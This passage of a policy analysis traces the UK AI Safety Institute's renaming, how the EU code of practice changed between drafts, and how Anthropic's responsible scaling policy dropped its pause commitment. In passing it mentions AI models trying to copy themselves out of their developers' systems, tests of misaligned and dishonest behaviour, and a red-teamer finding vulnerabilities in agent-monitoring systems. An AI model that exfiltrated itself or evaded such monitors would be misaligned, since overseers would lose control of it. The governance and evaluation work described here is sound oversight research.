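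Staffing and funding show no sign of a retreat. The institute had just over 30 researchers in May 2024. As of mid-2026, the AI Security Institute's *About* page reports more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October but did not say over how many years. These sums are hard to compare with the taskforce's initial £100 million, because the taskforce also had other jobs. The institute had tested 16 models by November 2024 and more than 30 by December 2025, so its pace of testing stayed roughly the same.

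The institute's legal powers have received less attention than its name. In Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* (November 2024), the institute's leaders welcomed government plans to put it on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. Kyle did not mention these plans in any of his February 2025 statements, but he assured the Munich audience that the institute's tests were not a "barrier to market access". In November 2026 the government was still asking companies to work with the institute. If ministers have dropped the plans, that could matter more than excluding bias from the institute's work, because developers who cooperate voluntarily can stop.

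### Three readings of the change

One reading is that the institute changed its name but not its work. Hogarth's account supports this, as does the emphasis on national security in the 2024 tests. But the criminal misuse team was new, and Beaumont's description of a shift in remit suggests that the work did change. The reading best fits the researchers who were already testing models for cyber skills or loss of control, since their work continued much as before.

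Critics such as Birtwistle interpret the change as a narrowing of the institute's remit. The documents support this interpretation, since the government promised in 2023 to examine bias and withdrew the promise in 2025. There is less evidence that the institute stopped a substantial research programme, because it had published so little on bias. The promise still had some value, because while bias was in the remit, a member of Parliament could ask why the institute was neglecting it. Ministers can now reply that bias is another body's responsibility.

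The third reading explains more of the record. In 2023 the government used "safety" in two senses, and in 2025 it kept only one. The broad sense, used in the founding paper, covers every kind of harm. The narrow sense appears in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, which limited the Bletchley summit to "frontier AI safety", chiefly misuse and loss of control. It acknowledged misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation as wider risks but said that existing international and domestic processes could best deal with them. Kyle made much the same argument about bias in 2025.

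This resembles Harding and Kirk-Giannini's distinction between the concept people believe they are applying and the one that governs what they do. The institute's official definition of safety was broad, but by the spring of 2024 its published tests mostly followed the narrow one. The new name brought its official description closer to its practice.

Whether the institute has stayed faithful to the original idea of safety therefore depends on which version counts as the original. As of 2026, the institute has kept the substance of the summit's idea under another name and added work on crime and social effects. Its remit is narrower than the one in the founding paper, however, because it has dropped a component that the paper names several times.

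The founding paper is the better baseline because it set out the institute's purpose, whereas the summit document set the agenda for a single meeting. Measured against the paper, the change is an altered adoption and a dilution, but a limited one. The mission stated in the paper was to avoid being surprised by rapid advances in AI. Testing for bias was part of the remit but not essential to that mission, because biased software is a familiar problem and seldom a sudden one. By contrast, the institute could not fulfil the mission if it stopped testing for dangerous skills or loss of control. Someone who takes the purpose to be preventing all harm from AI, as the paper's definition of safety might suggest, will judge the change more harshly.

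### Safety and security as rival labels

Ministers may have chosen the word "security" to please the new American administration. Kyle announced the new name a few days after the UK had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international agreement on AI at a summit in Paris. His statements neither confirm nor rule out this motive.

In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute saw a turn towards using advanced AI in defence, and cited the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory. Kyle said the partnership was meant to assess whether models' scientific abilities could be misused. The UK institute's published work since then fits Kyle's description better, because it consists overwhelmingly of tests and safeguards, although work for the armed forces might well be secret.

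The government has since started using the word "safety" again, mostly in its narrow sense. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) described the institute's field as "AI safety and security". In November the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) proposed an international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, with the principle that people must always stay in control of AI.

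The proposal drew on a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the passages that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee. In them, the directors say that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they stress that they are highly uncertain. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they also see no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham credited Sunak with founding the "AI Security Institute", but the institute was given that name after Sunak had left office.

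The United States made a bigger change of name in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as a break with censorship and regulation imposed in the name of national security. CAISI's tasks still include testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, which the British and American institutes had already done together on models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. Under their new names, the two bodies jointly assessed the cyber skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026. CAISI must also oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, an aim that Kyle's announcements did not include.

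The international network that links these bodies first met in November 2024, with ten members, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By December 2025 it had been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it still used that name when it met in Seoul in July 2026. The new name describes the members' method but does not specify whether they are measuring a danger to safety, to security or to neither. Australia, which signed a partnership with the British institute in May 2026, still calls its body an AI Safety Institute.

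## The EU code of practice: requirements changed between drafts

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI went through three public drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the European Commission published the final version that July. Some requirements became weaker and others became stricter. The drafters took one requirement, a level of protection against theft, from a research report. The final code hardly mentions that level by name but keeps much of what it required.

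### Four versions in eight months

The AI Act sets broad duties for developers of the most capable models, those with systemic risk. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. The voluntary code describes one way to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is limited to models with systemic risk.

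The Commission's AI Office chose 13 outside experts to write the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. According to *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), the criteria included expertise and a lack of financial interests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one group, and Markus Anderljung, a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair of another. At least one of the researchers whose ideas were under discussion therefore helped write the text.

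Around 1,000 stakeholders were involved in the process, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) gave participants less than a month, until 28 November, to comment on the first draft, and received 354 responses. The second draft followed on 19 December. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), the chairs warned that a passage might be unchanged only because they had not reached it yet. They published the third draft on 11 March 2025. The Act had set 2 May as the deadline for the final code, which came out more than two months late.

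### RAND's security levels

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, proposed five levels of protection against such theft.

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and staff of AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill, money and time. They then listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees, and asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each would be for each class. A defence against an attack belongs to the lowest level at which the attackers scored above 1 for that attack.

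Level 1 should stop an amateur who spends a few days and up to $1,000 on the attempt, and level 2 should stop a capable individual with several weeks and $10,000. RAND describes the attackers at level 3 as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to $1 million and major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no existing access to the target. Level 3 also covers insider threats, such as a disgruntled employee. Levels 4 and 5 are for attacks by states.

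For each level, RAND describes a benchmark system with the measures it considers the minimum for stopping attackers at that level. At level 3, the developer keeps the weights on dedicated, centrally controlled devices. Authorised staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive operations need approval from more than one person. Guards or locks protect the data centres at all times, and staff regularly search them for intruders and unauthorised devices. A well-funded, elite outside team tests the security by trying to break in. The system also needs two independent layers of security, because defenders at this level must assume that attackers will have unexpected access or abilities.

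RAND wanted to make models harder to steal, and it wanted companies, governments and other outsiders to share an understanding of what a company's security measures achieve. Companies that set their own security requirements can disagree widely about what is enough. That may be acceptable if a break-in would hurt only the company, but the theft of a dangerous model could harm many other people.

RAND, however, described the benchmarks for these levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expected security teams to adapt them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), covers the techniques behind AI models and likewise calls its framework descriptive rather than prescriptive.

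### From a minimum to a reference

The first draft covered safety and security in a single measure, and some participants asked for more concrete requirements. In response, the second draft required security "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark" (security level 3) and encouraged developers to go further if they expected attacks by states. The chairs said they anticipated feedback on this level.

The third draft required developers to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". This was a firm minimum, but developers could meet it without following RAND's list of measures, because it referred to the goal of level 3, which is to stop a certain class of attacker. The same commitment mentioned reaching levels 4 and 5, under conditions set out in its more detailed measures.

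METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample safety framework, based on this draft, for developers to adapt. A developer using it would promise to meet at least "RAND SL3 security goals". Anyone who knew RAND's report could tell from that phrase which attackers the developer aimed to defend against.

In the final version, Measure 6.1 requires each developer to define its own "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers its security is meant to stop. RAND's report now appears only as an example of "relevant guidance". In its report to the AI Office on each model, the developer explains how far its security follows such guidance or international standards.

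Under the final code, each developer chooses its own security goal but cannot set it below RAND's level 3, even though the code no longer names that level. Measure 6.1 requires the goal to cover threats "including" insiders and "non-state external threats", and the glossary of the final *Safety and Security Chapter* says that "including" introduces a minimum. The glossary defines non-state external threats as attacks roughly comparable to those of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with major existing infrastructure but no access to the target. This definition matches RAND's description of the level 3 attacker almost word for word, with euros in place of dollars.

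The definition of insiders is even wider than RAND's, covering accidental leaks and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems.

The changes weakened protection against attacks by states. Measure 6.1 adds "other expected threat actors" and requires developers to consider the current and expected capabilities of their models, but developers decide for themselves whether to expect an attack by a foreign intelligence service. Even a developer with a very dangerous model could conclude that it doesn't expect one. The AI Office could challenge that conclusion, but the final text doesn't name a security level that it could cite.

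The final version also protects less than the earlier drafts, which covered training code, unpublished techniques and other secrets as well as weights. The final commitment covers the model and its physical infrastructure. This could matter a great deal, because a thief who learned the latest techniques could save years of work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. RAND's 2024 report dealt only with weights, so the drafts had widened its idea and the final version returned to the original scope.

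A new exemption covers any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. Guarding such a model heavily would achieve little, because a thief could get a better one for free. RAND likewise excluded models whose weights are not critical to protect.

### The measures in Appendix 4

The final chapter limits how a developer may reach a security goal, which would achieve little if the developer could choose any means. Appendix 4 lists objectives and a specific measure for each. A developer may replace any of these measures, but only with others that achieve the same objective, and it must justify the replacement to the AI Office.

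Much of the list matches RAND's level 3. Developers must keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights and set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. They must also encrypt the weights, restrict who can use them and inspect data centres for unauthorised people and equipment. Employees with access to the weights need background checks. The appendix also includes a measure that RAND places at level 4, *confidential computing*, which uses special hardware to protect data during processing, but requires it only "as appropriate".

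The code also omits other parts of RAND's level 3. It does not require two independent layers of security, which RAND considers foundational at that level. Developers do not have to store weights on dedicated devices, which the second draft required, or check their suppliers' security to the same standard as their own.

The rule on outside reviews also became weaker. The second draft called for frequent security reviews by an accredited third party. The final appendix requires independent reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", which leaves a company to judge its own competence. RAND makes external reviews mandatory from level 2. Dropping this requirement matters more than dropping the name "RAND", because a company that has misjudged its security may well have misjudged its expertise too.

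The final code is aimed at the same attackers as level 3 and keeps most of its central measures, but it drops a few essential safeguards and the common scale. It is closer to level 3 than a search for "RAND" would suggest. Without the scale, though, competitors and independent researchers can no longer compare two companies by the level each has reached.

### External evaluation, discrimination and performance indicators

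Three other provisions changed in different ways.

| Provision | Second draft | Third draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation before release | For "a subset of the systemic risks" | Required "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe" | Required, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" or the developer finds no qualified evaluator |
| Large-scale discrimination | On the list of risks that developers commit to "treating" as systemic | Moved to risks for possible consideration | "Non-discrimination" is among examples that developers "will draw upon" |
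| Key performance indicators | "Potential" indicators, many with targets | "Does not include KPIs" | None |

The requirement for *external evaluation* became stricter after the second draft. That draft required outside assessment of a risk before release only if the developer lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself or could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market. The chairs explained that developers had objected to a strict mandate because there were still few qualified assessors and because they feared the rule would become a form of official approval before release. Other participants wanted mandatory testing, and the third draft moved closer to their position by making external assessment the default.

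The final version keeps that default but has two exceptions. Under one, a developer can skip external evaluation if its model is similar in risk to a "safe reference model", scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known differences that could materially increase the risk. This is sensible when the model is a slightly altered version of one that has been through the whole process. But a model can also serve as the reference if it was on the market before the code came out in July 2025 and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, and such a model may never have been externally evaluated. This loophole should matter less over time, since new leading models will usually outscore those older ones.

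The second exception covers developers that search early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but cannot appoint one. The second draft let them rely on their own assessment if they explained why. They must now also allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. An evaluator cannot stop a release under either version.

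The final glossary defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. It is unclear whether a small company that earns most of its income from testing one developer's models would qualify. If the AI Office decides that such a company does, it will have stretched the word "independent" in Sartori's sense.

The second draft listed five risks that every developer had to treat as systemic: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of human oversight and "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Its examples of discrimination included automated decisions about large numbers of people and biased patterns that spread from one model to the many products built on it. The final list has four risks and omits discrimination. When a developer looks for further systemic risks, it must still consider non-discrimination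 as an example, and the code lists "discriminatory bias" among the tendencies that can cause such risks. But the developer may then conclude that its own model poses no systemic risk of this kind.

There are legal arguments for and against treating bias as a systemic risk. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most advanced capabilities. Bias does not fit this well, because much simpler software can also discriminate against thousands of job applicants. Yet the same definition expressly mentions harm to fundamental rights, and the most capable models may spread bias further because so many companies build on them. The final version leaves bias off its compulsory list, which is consistent with the first argument. This narrowing resembles the UK government's decision to exclude bias from the AI Security Institute's focus, except that EU developers must still consider bias.

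The *key performance indicators*, dozens of numerical targets proposed in the second draft, later disappeared altogether. For example, large developers would collect evidence through at least three kinds of monitoring for 75% of the risks at the highest tiers, and share three new evaluation tools with at least five other organisations. The chairs called the indicators preliminary, and one indicator appears under two different measures, which suggests haste.

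Some of these would have been easy to game. A developer could have met one target by sharing three trivial tools. Many of the others repeated a requirement and added "target: 100%", so the code lost little when the chairs removed them. In the third draft, the chairs said they had strengthened the reporting requirements instead, and the final version requires details that are harder to fake, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. But the monitoring target would have let the AI Office see quickly that a developer was doing too little. The final version requires "appropriate" monitoring and lists methods that developers must take into account, which leaves more room for dispute.

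### Requirements that became stricter

Evaluators who test a model after its release gained the most from later changes. Under the second draft, developers could have made them wait 60 days before publishing their findings. The final code normally limits the wait to 30 business days, or about six weeks. Developers must also give a suitable number of evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its written reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can use that last version to find out what someone could do with the model after getting round its protections. Models that count as similarly safe or safer are exempt.

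Developers must now give anyone who evaluates a model before release enough time to do it properly, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. The second draft required "enough time" but did not specify a number of days.

The copyright chapter also became stricter. The third draft called for reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of models reproducing protected works, while the final chapter requires technical safeguards to prevent them from doing so. The final code also extends the time developers must keep records of serious incidents to at least five years.

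Counting the commitments would not reveal these changes in requirements. The third draft had 16 commitments on safety and security and the final chapter has ten, mostly because the drafters merged some of them. For instance, the third draft had separate commitments for writing a safety framework, reviewing whether it was adequate and assessing risks throughout a model's life. All three are now measures under the first commitment. External assessment moved to an appendix and to the measure on monitoring.

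A few changes during this reorganisation affected the substance. The rule against retaliating against whistleblowers no longer has its own commitment, and the final chapter deals with whistleblowers only in connection with a measure on "healthy risk culture". The second draft required developers to review their frameworks every six months, but the final version requires a review every 12 months, or sooner if something suggests that the framework is no longer adequate.

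### Did lobbying cause the changes?

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics, reported that large technology companies had had privileged access to the drafting process. They also pointed to identical wording in Google's and Microsoft's papers on the code.

The drafters' own documents support the claim about access. The second and third drafts list workshops for developers, led by the chairs and vice-chairs, among the main features of the process. In March 2025 the European Commission announced that the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations to additional workshops, but by then only one round of drafting was left. Developers are worth consulting separately because they know which tests and security measures are practical, but they also have the strongest interest in lighter rules.

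Identical wording is good evidence that two companies coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association, but it does not show that the drafters did what the companies asked. To show that, an investigator would need to find that a change followed a company's request and that the drafters had no other likely reason to make it. The evidence would be stronger if the drafters had adopted the company's exact words, particularly if nobody else had proposed them. Even then, they might have done so because they agreed with the company's argument.

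The two groups published their report after the third draft but before the final version. It can help explain why the indicators were removed or why discrimination was taken off the compulsory list, but not why the RAND minimum was dropped afterwards.

For some changes, the best evidence of influence comes from the chairs, who explained in boxes throughout the second draft what they had changed and why. An earlier measure had required a developer's report to the AI Office to match the document the developer used for its own release decision. Some respondents said this was onerous and might lead legal departments to restrict staff who wanted to research systemic risks. The chairs cited these objections when they removed the requirement. This is clear evidence that feedback changed the text, although the objections were also reasonable.

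Developers influenced the code but did not get everything they wanted. Their objections to external assessment helped to shape the second draft, but the third draft moved away from their position.

### The chairs' explanation

The chairs say that the Act limited what they could write. Their statement on the final version, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, mentions "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but does not explain individual changes. The drafts give more detail about the legal limits. The code helps developers comply with the Act and cannot create a separate law. The second draft notes that "systemic risk" must mean the same for all developers, including those that never sign, so parts of its list of such risks might belong in guidelines from the AI Office.

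The chairs also had to respect *proportionality*, a principle of EU law that requires a measure to be suitable for its purpose and necessary to achieve it, without imposing an excessive burden. They thought the safety chapter would apply to only about five to 15 companies, but feared that the Act's compute threshold might extend it to hundreds of models. Requirements that a large company could easily afford would then become harder to justify.

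These limits may help to explain why the drafters dropped the reference to RAND. The Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for a model and its physical infrastructure, and the final commitment uses almost the same words. A rule requiring a particular security level from an American research report would have been harder to defend as a reading of the Act, especially when RAND had warned against treating the levels as a standard. But legal caution does not fully explain why the drafters left out level 3's two layers of security and regular outside reviews. They could have written these into Appendix 4 without naming RAND, as they did with RAND's description of attackers.

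### Who signed, and how the Commission can enforce the rules

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google also warned that parts of the code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe.

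Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it, so it has to show by other means that it complies. Even for companies that sign, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as the code states.

The Commission could not enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will use these powers.

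Much will depend on the AI Office's staff, because the final code replaced several fixed requirements with judgments. The staff will have to decide whether a company was right not to expect an attack by a state, or whether its security team has enough expertise to do without outside reviewers. The chairs urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and to raise pay for technical experts. They also noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had recruited leading experts without a regulation to enforce. Without enough skilled staff, the AI Office would struggle to question developers' choices, which would weaken the code's flexible rules in practice.

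### Choosing the baseline

Whether the final code diluted its requirements depends on what it is compared with. The AI Act is the right baseline for judging whether the code meets its legal purpose. By that standard, the security rules add detail to the Act rather than dilute it, because the Act requires only adequate cybersecurity, whereas the code describes a minimum attacker and dozens of measures. But the Act is a poor baseline for tracing RAND's idea. It never mentions security levels, so a code that used nothing from RAND could still have been faithful to the Act.

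An early draft is useful for finding out when a requirement changed, and sometimes who asked for the change, but it is weak evidence of what the code ought to contain. The chairs had told participants that the second draft was a work in progress, and some of its proposals deserved to be dropped. Whether the final code looks stricter or looser can also depend on which draft it is compared with. Its rules on external evaluation are stricter than those in the second draft, but in one respect looser than those in the third. The third draft required external risk assessments, and model evaluations were only one part of them.

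Whether RAND's idea survived has to be judged against RAND's report. By that standard, the third draft already seems to have altered the idea, making it stronger by turning advice into a minimum requirement. The final version kept the level 3 attacker and is closer to RAND's wish that companies adapt the levels to their circumstances. But it removed the common way for outsiders to compare companies, which RAND also wanted. A company's right to adapt the measures also can't justify leaving out regular external reviews, which RAND expects even of a company defending itself against a single hacker with $10,000.

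## Responsible scaling policies: what happened to the commitment to pause

A responsible scaling policy is a set of rules that an AI developer writes for itself, specifying which safeguards its models need if they have certain dangerous capabilities. "Scaling" means building more capable models, mostly by using more computing power. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Other companies and several governments later adopted parts of the idea. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise, to pause if its safeguards were not ready. By then the EU's code of practice contained a similar rule.

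### The idea in 2023

The original idea had five components:

- *Capability thresholds:* The developer specifies in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous for its current safeguards.
- *Tests:* It regularly checks whether its models are approaching a threshold.
- *Linked safeguards:* Each threshold has its own required protections against misuse and theft.
- *A commitment to pause:* If a model reaches a threshold before the protections are ready, the developer stops training or releasing such models until they are.
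- *Outside accountability:* People outside the company can check whether it is following the policy.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which became stricter as models became more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a threshold from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. A model reached this threshold if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

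Suppose Anthropic asks two groups of science graduates to plan the production of a dangerous virus, and the group using a new model does far better than the group without it. The model has then reached the threshold and needs the third level of safeguards, ASL-3, which includes filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. If Anthropic cannot put these safeguards in place immediately, it may use quicker measures that give the same assurance. If it cannot do that either, it must withdraw the model and offer a less capable one or, if the weights are not secure, delete the weights. In the meantime, it may not train another model that is as capable or more capable.

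This kind of rule can win support from people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive, because it restricts little until a model reaches the threshold. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes it as a de facto compromise. Many people who feared a catastrophe found it acceptable for Anthropic to keep building models because they believed it would stop if it could not meet its own conditions.

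The commitment to pause had exceptions from the start. When METR introduced the idea, it warned that cautious developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It suggested a clause allowing a company to continue scaling if its competitors posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried every other way to prevent that risk, including lobbying intensively for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own scaling was no longer safe.

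Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* how Anthropic's own exception widened. The first version of the policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed one if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards while urging the US government to act.

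### Did the policy promise as much as its name?

The words "responsible" and "commitment" soon led to a dispute. One critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, for how long, or which safeguards would allow it to resume. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy, which committed Anthropic to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures.

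Hubinger was right that the policy named a trigger, but it also let Anthropic revise the whole document, including the trigger. Some of the company's staff apparently described the policy as more binding than that. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to a mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens.

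Others doubted that a pause by one company was desirable. *We're not ready*, an essay from the early debate over pausing and responsible scaling, warned that a partial pause could let people less concerned about the risks race ahead, and that protective measures might then fall even further behind capabilities. Anthropic gave much the same reason when it dropped the commitment in 2026.

### From company policies to law

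In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published a non-binding list of emerging safety practices for AI companies that included "responsible capability scaling". Despite the slightly different name, it was close to the original idea. Companies would set thresholds, decide in advance which safeguards each threshold required, and prepare to pause if those safeguards were missing.

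At a second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more had joined by December 2025. They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and could meet the commitment on outside scrutiny just by explaining what part outsiders played, if any.

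By December 2025, 12 developers had published frontier safety policies. Most used a name other than "responsible scaling policy", such as OpenAI's "Preparedness Framework" or Google DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework". METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six policies had both kinds of halting condition, and Cohere's had neither.

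These counts treat all policies with a halting condition the same, although some of the conditions are fairly weak. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. At OpenAI, however, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Google DeepMind can treat its security as adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, so its standard falls if theirs does. One of xAI's conditions for release is that a model gives dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK.

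California's SB 53 turned the voluntary practice into a legal duty but left out the pause. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessors, and how it reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. A developer could apparently meet the review requirement by explaining that its chief executive weighs the evidence case by case. New York's amended RAISE Act takes the same approach.

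The EU code's Measure 4.2 is closer to the policies of 2023. Developers that sign the code may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must act to make them acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the developer defines measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

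| Adopted version | Thresholds | Tests | Linked safeguards | Pause | Outside accountability | Whose standard must the company meet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK practices, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None, because it was advice |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In extreme cases | Partly | Its own |
| 12 company policies, 2025 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 specify when | Up to 9 of 12 | 9 for deployment, 8 for development | All 12, but some of it is internal | Its own |
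| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Company describes them | Company describes them | Company describes them | No | Company describes it | Its own, enforced by law |
| EU code, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Its own, but the AI Office can challenge it |

In California and New York, publishing a framework has largely replaced meeting a standard. The law can punish a company for breaking its own rules, but it does not specify how strict those rules must be. A cautious lawyer therefore has a reason to keep ambitious promises out of the legally required document. Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties, according to Williams and Freund, and its responsible scaling policy remains voluntary. The EU also lets companies draft their own criteria, but a developer that finds a risk unacceptable by those criteria may not just report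 it and carry on.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if careful companies paused alone, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

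The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help experts design new biological weapons, the policy recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4, the first level meant to stop attacks by states. For such models, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use. The policy also recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This is close to a safety case, but Anthropic has no unconditional duty to produce one.

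Under its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a good case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse than theirs.

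Neither situation is likely to occur often. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so clear evidence of a lead will be hard to find. A single careless competitor would rule out the second situation. Both promises also apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly meaning those that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

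Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones, on models that can help a science graduate build a biological weapon. But its policy no longer requires it to withdraw such a model if those protections fail. Williams and Freund consider it unclear whether the company would pause in that case.

Anthropic changed its thresholds too. The old policy had two for automated AI research, and a model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks of misaligned behaviour. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but wrote that it was becoming harder to be confident about this. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the lower threshold and kept only one resembling the higher. The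 timing looks bad, although the person who led the rewrite says he had been arguing for it for about a year.

### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

In place of the pause, version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and, every three to six months, a Risk Report. The Risk Reports cover all of Anthropic's public models, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the overall risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If the decision to continue depends largely on the comparison with competitors, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

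The *Roadmap* lists safety goals with target dates, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. One was to build an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Outsiders can easily follow this progress, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

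Outside accountability has arguably improved since the 2023 policies. The policy requires an external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reader would need to assess the risk. Anthropic has gone further than this. METR reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report. One of its staff also spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. However, reviewers can only criticise a decision to proceed and cannot prevent it.

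### Changes after version 3.0

Anthropic issued four more versions by July 2026, and none restored the commitment. Version 3.1, from April, clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers, which made the process somewhat more independent. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

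Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, changes the definition of a highly capable model, on which the promises to delay depend. A model now counts as highly capable if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. The second test is not met if AI tools dramatically speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant.

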